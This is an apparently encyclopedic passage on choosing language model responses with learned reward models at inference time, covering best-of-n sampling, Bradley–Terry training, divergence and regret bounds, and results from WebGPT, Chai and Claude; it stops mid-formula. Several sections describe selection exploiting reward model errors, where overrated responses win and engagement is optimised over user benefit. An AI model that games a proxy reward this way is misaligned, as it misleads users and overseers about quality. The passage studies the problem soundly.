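# Using learned reward models to select language model responses at inference time

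## How a reward model chooses among a language model's responses

A language model gives different responses when given the same prompt more than once, and some are better than others. A common way to exploit this is to generate several responses, score each with a reward model, and show the user only the one with the highest score. Developers train the reward model, usually on human judgements about which of two responses is better, to assign a single number to a prompt and response. The language model's weights don't change, so researchers classify the procedure as inference-time alignment, which means improving a model's output while it is in use instead of by further training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques.

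When a program can check the answer, as unit tests check code, a system can return any response that passes and does not need a reward model. Most requests cannot be checked this way, so a reward model is used to estimate the quality of each response. These estimates are sometimes wrong, and researchers disagree about how much a system should rely on them when choosing a response.

### Sampling several responses

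A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities computed for its tokens at each step. Each draw affects the probabilities of later tokens, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge after a few words and give different answers.

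A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled responses vary. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1 but change to about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches one, and repeated samples become copies of each other. Selection therefore needs a temperature well above zero. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for rejection sampling, a training method that generates and scores responses in the same way but then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones.

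The reference model is the language model that generates the candidate responses. The notation p(y | x) means the probability that it generates response y to prompt x.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one consistently. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives this as the reason comparison data is so widespread. Each training example therefore consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model, which converts the language model's final internal state into one number, the score s(x, y).

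A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred response beats rejected response). For two responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is 0.55 if the annotator preferred the first and 0.85 if they preferred the second. In the second case, the update narrows the gap or reverses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

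Annotators can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses full rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to more than two responses.

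The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to both leaves the result unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, the reward function that Pukdee and colleagues derive for one kind of preference data includes an arbitrary term c(x), with one value for each prompt. A score of 0.9 for an answer about tax law and 0.6 for a poem therefore does not show that the answer is better than the poem. Training also does not justify a rule such as "decline to answer if the best score is below 0.5". Scores may be roughly comparable across prompts because one network produces them all, but the loss does not require this.

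Bradley–Terry also rests on a strong assumption about people's preferences. It gives every response a single strength, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert lists such circular preferences among the ways in which practice departs from theory. More fundamentally, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if people only ever supply comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering those comparisons imply.

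Some systems skip this training and prompt a general language model to judge the responses. According to Lambert, these judges tend to perform worse than dedicated reward models on reward model benchmarks. A selection rule can use scores from either.

### Best-of-n sampling

The best-known selection rule has three steps:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt, independently, from the reference model.
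2. Run the reward model on the prompt together with each response, which gives n scores.
3. Return the response with the highest score, breaking ties in any way.

Suppose n is 4 and the reward model gives responses A, B, C and D scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Best-of-n sampling returns D, and the user does not see the other three.

The rule uses only the order of the scores. It would still have returned D if D had scored 0.61 or 90. Multiplying all four scores by ten would not change the choice either, although under the Bradley–Terry formula it would raise the chance that a person prefers D to C from 57% to 95%. The rule therefore ignores the reward model's confidence in the ranking, which several alternatives to best-of-n are designed to use.

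The only parameter is n, the number of responses sampled from the reference model. When n = 1, there is no selection, and the user gets the reference model's ordinary output. As n grows, the output shifts towards responses that the reference model rarely produces and the reward model scores highly.

### Selection as a contextual bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A player must choose among several machines, each of which pays out at an unknown rate. In a contextual bandit problem, the player gets some information before choosing. For example, a news site identifies a visitor, picks a story for the front page, and records whether the visitor clicked on it. The site can't observe what would have happened with a different story.

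In response selection, the prompt is the context, the response is the action, and the response's quality is the reward. Zhu and colleagues model preference learning this way, and *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-n in the same terms. A one-step model is enough in the standard set-up because the response does not determine the next prompt and the reward applies to the whole response. In a long conversation, each response helps determine the next prompt, so a model with several steps fits better.

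Choosing a response differs from a textbook bandit problem in two ways. First, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, so no rule can compare them all, and the reference model has to propose a few. Second, the true reward is unknown when the response is chosen. The learned score s(x, y) is an estimate of it, much as a news site might estimate click rates from past visitors. Best-of-n is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, restricted to n sampled actions. It can fail because none of the n responses is good, which more sampling can fix, or because the reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, which more sampling can make worse.

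How much a system can do about the second failure depends on what information it has. The literature covers three settings that differ in this respect and are easy to confuse.

In the simplest setting, the only source of information about response quality is a finished reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward model as given and studies how best to use it on a single prompt. No new evidence about true quality arrives, so there is nothing to explore in the bandit sense.

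The system's designer may instead have a fixed log. Zhu and colleagues study what policy to derive from comparisons that annotators have already made. Schweisthal and colleagues use a log in which each entry has one prompt, one response and one observed outcome. In one of their examples, a car manufacturer has collected user feedback on a third-party in-car assistant and can sample from the underlying model but not alter it. The designer can use this kind of log to check whether a selection rule would have improved outcomes, provided the logged responses resemble those the rule would return.

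A system that collects feedback during use can choose what to ask the user. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) generate a pool of 20 text responses, or 40 images, and show the user two at a time. One is the current favourite, and the other is the candidate that could beat it by the most under some set of preferences consistent with the user's earlier answers. The method stops asking when no candidate could beat the favourite by more than a small margin. *AERO* (2026) applies a related idea to training the language model. Several reward models, each updated as new comparisons come in, vote on the candidates, and the method uses their disagreement to allocate a limited number of further comparisons.

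A result from one of these settings does not necessarily hold in the others. For example, methods that learn by asking questions cannot work in a system that receives no answers.

### Regret and two measures of success

Regret is how far a selection rule falls short of a stated comparison policy, which need not be a policy one could run. Zhu and colleagues use the best possible policy under the true reward. Huang and colleagues allow any policy with a high true reward, and their guarantee depends on which one the reader picks.

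Returned responses can fall short on either of two measures, expected true reward or win rate. Expected true reward is the average quality of the responses on a numerical scale. Win rate is the probability that a returned response is preferable to one from a stated baseline, with a tie counting as half a win. The baseline may be the reference model or a strong outside model, as in the AlpacaEval benchmark.

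To illustrate both, suppose that each of the four responses has a true reward, which the selection rule cannot observe, and that the reference model produces each response with equal probability.

| Response | Score | True reward | Win rate against a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 37.5% |

Best-of-n returns D. Its regret against a policy that returns C is 0.4 in expected true reward and 50 percentage points in win rate. If C were worth 8 instead of 0.8, the regret in expected reward would rise to 7.6, but the regret in win rate would stay the same, because win rate measures how often one response beats another, not by how much.

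Sriraman and Block point out that the two measures agree up to a constant factor when responses are either right or wrong. If the reference model is right 40% of the time and the selected responses are right 70% of the time, the win rate is 65%, which is 50% plus half the 30-point gain in accuracy. For essays, advice and conversation, the two measures can disagree and so favour different selection rules.

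### Counting samples, and coverage

A fair comparison of selection rules must also account for the computation they use. Huang and colleagues propose the sample-and-evaluate framework, in which an algorithm draws responses from the reference model and learns only each response's score and its probability under the reference model. The algorithm's computation is measured by the number of responses it draws. This makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that draws a given number of responses. The framework leaves out much else, including the length of the responses and whether they can be drawn in parallel.

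The version in Sriraman and Block supplies the scores but not the probabilities, which is closer to what a company has when it rents a model through an interface that returns only text. Best-of-n, unlike some competing methods, works under that restriction.

The number of samples a selection rule needs depends on how often the reference model produces a good response. If a good response has probability 1/50, the chance that n samples include none is (49/50)ⁿ. That chance is 36% with 50 samples, and it takes about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one good response. If the probability is 1/5,000, it takes about 15,000 samples to have the same chance.

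Coverage generalises this to a whole comparison policy. The comparison policy gives response y with probability q(y | x), and the ratio q(y | x) / p(y | x) is large for responses that it gives often and the reference model gives rarely. Average coverage is the mean of this ratio over responses drawn from the comparison policy, and worst-case coverage is its largest value over all responses. Smaller values of both are better.

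If the comparison policy always gives the one good response, which has probability 1/50 under the reference model, average and worst-case coverage are both 50. If the policy instead gives some other response once in a thousand times, and the reference model produces that response once in a million times, the ratio for that response is 1,000. Average coverage rises only to about 51, but worst-case coverage rises from 50 to 1,000.

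It therefore matters which of the two a theorem assumes. Long responses multiply many small differences in token probability, so the worst-case figure can be extremely large even for a comparison policy whose average is unremarkable. Sriraman and Block think a bound on the worst case is unlikely to hold for sensible comparison policies outside right-or-wrong tasks. They state their results with a measure that includes only the excess over a chosen level M, which is the sum of q(y | x) − M × p(y | x) over all responses where that difference is positive. In the altered example, with M at 100, only the rare response counts, and the sum is 0.09%. A simpler tail version of coverage, the probability that a response from the comparison policy has a ratio of at least M, is never smaller than this sum and is 0.1% here.

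Coverage measures only whether the samples include a good response. With 150 samples, the reward model must still rank that response above as many as 149 others.

### The competing views

Some researchers would simply return the highest-scoring response and choose n carefully. Huang and colleagues, among others, argue that the selection rule should discount very high scores, because the score can keep rising with n after accuracy has begun to fall. Another group also compares the responses themselves, and treats agreement among most of the samples as evidence for an answer, separate from the scores. Those who take the bandit framing most seriously want explicit estimates of uncertainty, evaluation from logs and, where users can answer, well-chosen questions. Other researchers doubt that choosing among finished responses is the best use of a reward model. They would use it to steer the text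 as the language model writes it, or to train the language model so that one response is enough.

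## The case for returning the highest-scoring response

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest selection rule, and its defenders argue that more elaborate rules can do little better. They argue mathematically that almost no method can raise the score more for the same amount of change to the reference model's output. On the practical side, they say developers have used it since 2020, on tasks from summarising to programming, without retraining the language model.

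### How highly the returned response ranks

The quantile u of a response is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Quantiles suit best-of-n because it uses only the order of the scores. Unlike raw scores, quantiles also put all prompts on one scale, which is why Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) convert scores to quantiles in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*.

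Suppose that no two responses have the same score. The quantile of one random response is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n draws n such numbers and keeps the largest. The largest is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the returned response's quantile:

density at u = n × u^(n−1)

Returning the highest-scoring of 4 samples makes the very best responses four times as likely as they are when sampling once from the reference model. Median responses become half as likely, and those near the bottom are almost never returned. The returned response is in the reference model's top tenth by score 34% of the time with 4 samples and 81% of the time with 16.

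*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the same result as a formula for whole responses. Best-of-n multiplies the reference model's probability p(y | x) of each response by n × u^(n−1), where u is the quantile of that response's score. Since u is at most 1, no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, however high its score.

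A quantile is also a probability of winning. A response with u = 0.9 has a 90% chance of outscoring a fresh draw from the reference model. The win rate of best-of-n against the reference model, judged by the reward model's own scores, is therefore the average value of u:

win rate = ∫₀¹ u × n × u^(n−1) du = n / (n + 1)

The highest-scoring of n responses outscores a single other response with probability n/(n + 1), which is 0.80 with 4 samples and 0.94 with 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain this result without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If we draw n + 1 responses and give best-of-n all but the last, each response is equally likely to have the highest score, so the top response is among the n given to best-of-n with probability n/(n + 1).

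Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. The second sample raises the win rate from 50% to 67%, while the seventeenth adds about a third of a percentage point.

Beirami and colleagues prove that n / (n + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate. Best-of-n falls below this limit when responses can tie or repeat. In the earlier example, if the reference model produces A, B, C and D with probability 1/4 each, four independent draws include D, the top scorer, only 68% of the time. The win rate by the reward model's scores is then 78%, slightly below the 80% given by the formula. By true reward it is only 52%, because D is worse than B and C. The formula describes only the win rate by the reward model's scores, so the user benefits only to the extent that those scores are accurate.

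### How far selection moves the output

A high score is easy to reach for a method that may change the output without limit. Researchers therefore compare methods by how much score they gain for a given departure from the reference model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy that gives response y with probability q(y | x), it is

KL = sum over all y of q(y | x) × log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) )

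The ratio inside the logarithm is the same one that defines coverage. KL divergence averages its logarithm over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives one response, to which the reference model assigns probability 1/50, has a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats.

There are two common reasons for keeping this number small. One is that a small divergence, according to Beirami and colleagues, is a sign that the new policy largely preserves the reference model's other abilities. The other is that the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model against a reward model and penalised KL divergence partly to keep its summaries similar to those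 the reward model had seen.

For best-of-n, the ratio of new to old probability is n × u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over the returned responses. That logarithm splits into log n and (n − 1) × log u. The average of log u under the density above is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is 0.64 nats with 4 samples, 1.84 with 16 and 5.91 with 1,000. Doubling n adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference model by this measure, even with many samples.

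For several years researchers treated the formula as an exact equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their example, the reference model gives one of two responses with equal probability, and the reward model prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the second response unless all n draws produce the first, so its probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the second response, and its KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps rising with n.

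The error arises because the derivation treats quantiles as continuous. When few distinct responses are likely, many quantiles correspond to the same text. Once the samples include the best response, further copies of it don't change the selection, but they still increase the KL divergence given by the formula. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the bound from the data processing inequality, which implies that converting a continuous quantity into a coarser one can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Turning quantiles into responses is such a conversion.

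How much the formula overstates the true divergence depends on how likely individual responses are. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for 16 samples and a δ of one in a million. If the top-scoring response has a probability well above 1/n, the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of n times that probability. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model, using a few prompts chosen to show contrasting cases. For prompts that leave little room for variation, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at about 20 samples.

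A proposed replacement estimate uses the reference model's probability for the response that best-of-n returned. It followed the true value closely in the proposing paper's numerical examples, but text-only interfaces do not supply the probability it needs. For long, open-ended responses, the old formula is usually accurate enough. Where it is wrong, it overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the reference model, so published comparisons that relied on it made best-of-n look worse than it was.

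### Why the trade is nearly the best available

The highest expected score that any policy can reach within a KL budget comes from a known formula:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(β × s(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the constant β sets how strongly high scores count and is larger for larger budgets. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to reach this optimal policy by changing the language model's weights. Both the optimal policy and best-of-n multiply the reference model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the score. The factor is the exponential of the score for the optimal policy and a power of the score's quantile for best-of-n.

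Gui and colleagues compare the two approaches when the aim is win rate, as judged by the scores, instead of average score. The optimal factor then becomes exp(c × u) for some constant c. Near the top of the ranking this is almost the same curve as u^(n−1). At a small distance t below the top, u^(n−1) equals (1 − t)^(n−1), which is close to exp(−(n − 1)t). Both factors therefore fall off exponentially as the rank drops. Since nearly all the returned responses come from the top, differences lower down hardly matter. The formulas in Gui and colleagues give these win rates:

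| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The shortfall is largest at two samples, where it is under one percentage point. This is the clearest optimality result because it holds for small n and for any distribution of scores without ties. In an example with only three possible responses, Beirami and colleagues found that the best-of-n policies achieved almost the same win rate as the optimal policies for a given KL divergence, even though they gave the responses quite different probabilities.

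How much a policy can raise the average score depends on how the scores are distributed. Mroueh shows that if the scores of the reference model's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ × √(2 × KL). At the divergence of best-of-16, this limit is 1.92 standard deviations. If the scores are exactly normal, the highest of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 achieves about 92% of the limit. Raising the limit requires a reference model that produces exceptional responses more often, rather than a better algorithm.

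*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) explains the match differently, using a simplified model of text. Each token is drawn independently from one fixed distribution and adds to the response's score an amount that depends only on which token it is. Only the proportions of the different tokens then affect the score. As responses get longer, the chance of unusual proportions shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by their KL divergence from the usual ones.

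A set of e^Δ samples will therefore typically include proportions up to about Δ nats away, and few beyond that. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of these, which is almost exactly what the optimal policy does with a budget of Δ. Yang and colleagues prove that the two converge as responses grow longer. In one of their examples, with three possible tokens and ten-token responses, three samples brought the average proportions very close to the optimum.

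In real text, each word depends on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Their score is a sum of local terms, each of which depends on neighbouring stretches of text. This includes a penalty for repetition but not a score for whether an argument is coherent. They prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by the length of the response, goes to zero.

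Both theorems require the number of samples to grow exponentially with length. At 0.11 nats per token, the rate in Yang and colleagues' example, a 100-token response would need about 60,000 samples. The theorems explain why best-of-n and optimal training behave alike, but a system that draws 16 long responses is far from meeting their conditions.

Mroueh also gives a bound for finite n on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy with a budget of log n nats. For scores between −M and M, the bound is

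√(2π) × (M/λ) × (e^(2M/λ) − 1) / √n

where 1/λ plays the role of β. The division by √n suggests that the two policies converge as n grows, but λ also has to fall to use up the larger budget. With scores in this range, the optimal policy's divergence cannot exceed 2M/λ, so a budget of log n requires e^(2M/λ) to be at least n. The bound then grows with n and is at least 13 nats at n = 16, which is too large to show that the policies are close. The better evidence for small n is Gui and colleagues' calculation for win rate and the comparison with the ceiling for average score.

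Balasundaram and Rameshwar also identify when the two policies are exactly the same for a single-step output. The scores must have a maximum value b, and their density must fall exponentially with distance below b. For any other continuous distribution of scores, best-of-n can come close to the other policy but not match it exactly. Ties between scores need not matter much. In their discrete example, with 100 equally likely outputs, scores chosen to follow this pattern and 10 samples, the divergence between the two policies is about 0.00002 nats.

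Best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence, but not for a given amount of computation, which is also a reasonable basis for comparison. Beirami and colleagues compare it with a rule that keeps sampling until a response reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of responses reach that score, the rule needs 1/w samples on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. Best-of-16 has a win rate of 94%. The rule's win rate is 92% at the same KL divergence and 97% at the same average number of samples.

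### What these results assume about the score

Most of the exact formulas assume that every response has a different score and that the scores form a continuous range. This is never strictly true, because language models produce discrete text. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *InfAlign* and note that the results are reasonably tight when each response is unlikely. Essays fit this condition better than one-word answers do.

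A more serious assumption is that the score measures what we want from a response. Every figure in the table would be the same if the reward model preferred false statements to true ones. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) make this point about the earlier claims of near-optimality, although two of them, Beirami and Mroueh, contributed to that earlier work. They write that the performance of best-of-n "depends critically on the quality of the proxy-reward model".

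Mroueh shows that the guarantee extends to true reward if the score is never wrong by more than ε on any response, which is a strong condition. The gain in true reward then differs from the gain in score by at most 2ε times a factor that is 0.78 for 16 samples and approaches 1 as n grows, so the difference never exceeds 2ε however many samples the system draws. But training does not ensure that a reward model is this accurate on every response. Its average error can be small while it badly overrates a few responses, and best-of-n favours those responses because it selects the highest score. Huang and colleagues assume only a small average error, and their regret bounds are less favourable to best-of-n, but Sriraman and Block defend it when the aim is win rate and n is well chosen.

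KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, by several methods and compared the results with best-of-8 on dialogue and summarisation. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. At comparable win rates, some of the fine-tuned models gave answers nearly twice as long as before. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in length.

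They argue from this that best-of-n has a practical advantage because it limits KL divergence through n alone, without estimating it. Training methods must estimate the divergence to penalise it, and may exploit errors in the estimate. However, the experiment does not measure the effect of reward model errors, because the model that ranked the eight responses also served as the judge.

### Early results

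Best-of-n is simple to use because it requires only samples and their scores. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, developers only have to update the reward model, which is much less expensive than retraining the language model. The disadvantage is that generation takes n times as much compute. Some methods, such as *BOND* (2024), therefore train a model to imitate the output of best-of-n in a single sample.

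Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, provided much of the template. They started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries, and filtered these down to 123,169. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the published data contains 64,832 comparisons. They built the reward model from a language model already fine-tuned for summarising and trained it on comparisons like these with the Bradley–Terry loss.

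Their main experiments used the reward model to train the language model, not to select among its responses. People preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also used best-of-n to compare its reward model with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. As the number of candidate summaries grew, choosing by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a lower level, than choosing with the reward model. This supports the central premise of best-of-n, that a model trained on people's choices can pick better responses than a fixed formula.

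Human judges will rarely confirm a win rate of 94%, because people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. In the same data, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. With this much disagreement, even a perfect selection rule will lose many individual comparisons.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, tested selection on longer answers in *WebGPT*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser and write answers with references, using demonstrations from people who did the same task. They also trained a reward model on comparisons between answers. The best system had 175 billion parameters and returned the highest-scoring of 64 answers. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit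 answers 69% of the time.

By the formula n / (n + 1), the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 64 should outscore a single answer from the same model about 98% of the time. In WebGPT, human judges preferred it 68% of the time. The difference reflects both errors in the reward model and disagreement among people, so the formula is a poor guide to human approval. Selection still did better than the main alternative, reinforcement learning against the reward model, which without selection produced answers that people preferred to the original model's 58% of the time.

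In mathematics, the true reward is easier to measure. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected about 8,500 problems at the level of primary school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. The verifier acts as a reward model, but it is trained on correctness labels instead of preferences.

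With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. The researchers would have expected about the same gain from making the language model 30 times larger. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to a growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The result mostly supports the case for best-of-n, since the decline began only after a large improvement and at a number of samples that few products would use. But it also shows that increasing n can reduce accuracy, even when the verifier was trained on correct labels.

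### Use in products and by laboratories

The clearest public test on a large commercial service comes from Chai Research's companion chatbots. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on users' behaviour, such as whether a conversation continued, rather than on judgements by paid labellers. The system generated several replies to each message and used the reward model to discard the low-scoring ones.

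In randomised tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, selection increased average conversation length by up to 70%. It also raised user retention by more than 30% for a chatbot built on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. These effects are large for a method that does not change the language model. However, both metrics reflect what the company wanted from its users, and a longer conversation is not necessarily better for the user.

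*Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made many independent attempts at a question. The model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it used computation equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model chose among them. It scored 78.2% without parallel sampling. Anthropic said at the time that this method was not available in its released product.

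For programming, Anthropic has combined a learned score with tests. When it announced Claude 4 in May 2025, it reported two scores for each model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. For the higher score, the system made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that failed the tests visible in the software project, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. In September 2025 the company reported a similar gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 77.2% to 82.0%.

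These gains of five to eight percentage points came on models that were among the strongest available when Anthropic released them, so selection can help strong reference models as well as weak ones. Anthropic did not report how much of the programming gain came from the tests and how much from the scoring model. The tests also removed some bad attempts before the scoring model could rank them highly, and most conversations and writing tasks have no comparable tests.

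Researchers still commonly use best-of-n as a standard of comparison. Balashankar and colleagues describe it as the dominant way to use more computation at inference time. Sriraman and Block observe that in earlier experiments, best-of-n with the ideal number of samples mostly outperformed the more cautious rule proposed by Huang and colleagues, either in the quality of its responses or in the number of samples it needed. That comparison assumes the ideal number has been found, and finding it is harder when the true reward is unknown.

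## The case for caution about high scores

A reward model's score is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. Best-of-n therefore tends to return responses that the reward model overrates. Some researchers conclude that a selection rule should discount very high scores, a principle called pessimism. Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot test its estimates. Zhu and colleagues apply it to logged preferences, and Huang and colleagues to choosing among sampled responses.

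### Reward model error limits every method

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error separately for each prompt. They average the squared difference between the score and the true reward over responses drawn from the reference model, and define ε as the square root of that average. A small ε still allows large errors on responses that the reference model rarely produces.

Suppose scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one in 10,000, which it scores at 1 although the true reward is 0. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error ε is 0.01. If no other response scores 1, best-of-n returns a misscored response whenever the samples include one. This happens about 0.2% of the time with 16 samples, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

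No method can avoid all of the loss that such errors cause. For any selection method, Huang and colleagues prove, there is a case in which its regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where C is the average coverage of the comparison policy. The comparison policy may favour responses that contribute little to ε. If it always gives a response that the reference model produces with probability 1/50, the score of that response can be wrong by 0.07 without raising ε above 0.01. Drawing more samples does not reveal the error, because the same reward model scores them all.

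### Where best-of-n falls short

For best-of-n, they prove an upper bound on regret with two terms. Leaving out constant factors, it is

C × log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

The first term falls as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term grows with n. Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, so the average squared error over the returned responses is at most n × ε², and its square root is at most √n × ε.

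If C is close to 1 and we ignore the logarithm, the two terms are equal when n = ε^(−2/3), and each equals ε^(2/3). For an ε of 0.01, this means about 22 samples and a regret of around 0.046, while the limit for the best possible method is around 0.01. The ratio between them grows as reward models improve. Making ε a thousand times smaller divides the limit for the best possible method by 1,000, but divides the best-of-n regret by only 100.

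A better proof could not remove this gap, because Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is a case with low average coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is at least of order ε^(2/3). The samples contain too little information to compete with the comparison policy when n is small, and best-of-n returns overrated responses too often when n is large. Even a developer who knew C and ε could not choose an n that avoids every such case.

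Best-of-n does much better when worst-case coverage, C∞, is small. The first term then falls exponentially, as exp(−n/C∞), so about C∞ × log(1/ε) samples are enough to make regret proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. C∞ is far larger than C for many comparison policies, but tasks with right and wrong answers are an exception. Suppose the reference model is right 40% of the time, and the comparison policy gives the same correct responses in the same proportions but never gives a wrong one. The comparison policy makes every correct response 2.5 times as likely, so average and worst-case coverage are both 2.5.

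All these results concern expected true reward, not win rate, the measure on which Sriraman and Block defend best-of-n.

### Measuring distance with χ² divergence

In best-of-n, n determines both how many responses the system considers and how strongly it favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two. They limit selection with a penalty on χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), which they define for a policy q as

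χ² = ½ × average of (q(y | x) / p(y | x) − 1)² over responses from the reference model

This equals half of C(q) − 1, where C(q) is the average coverage of q itself. Some authors leave out the factor of ½.

Average coverage limits the damage that reward model errors can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over q's responses is at most √C(q) × ε. A policy with a small χ² divergence therefore cannot often return badly overrated responses.

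KL divergence gives no comparable protection. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model 90% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response, which the reference model produces once in a million draws. Its KL divergence is 1.06 nats, less than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, but its χ² divergence is about 5,000, compared with 3.6 for best-of-16. If the reward model wrongly scored that response at 1 instead of 0, its average squared error would increase by only a millionth.

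The policy that maximises the average score minus β times the χ² divergence is

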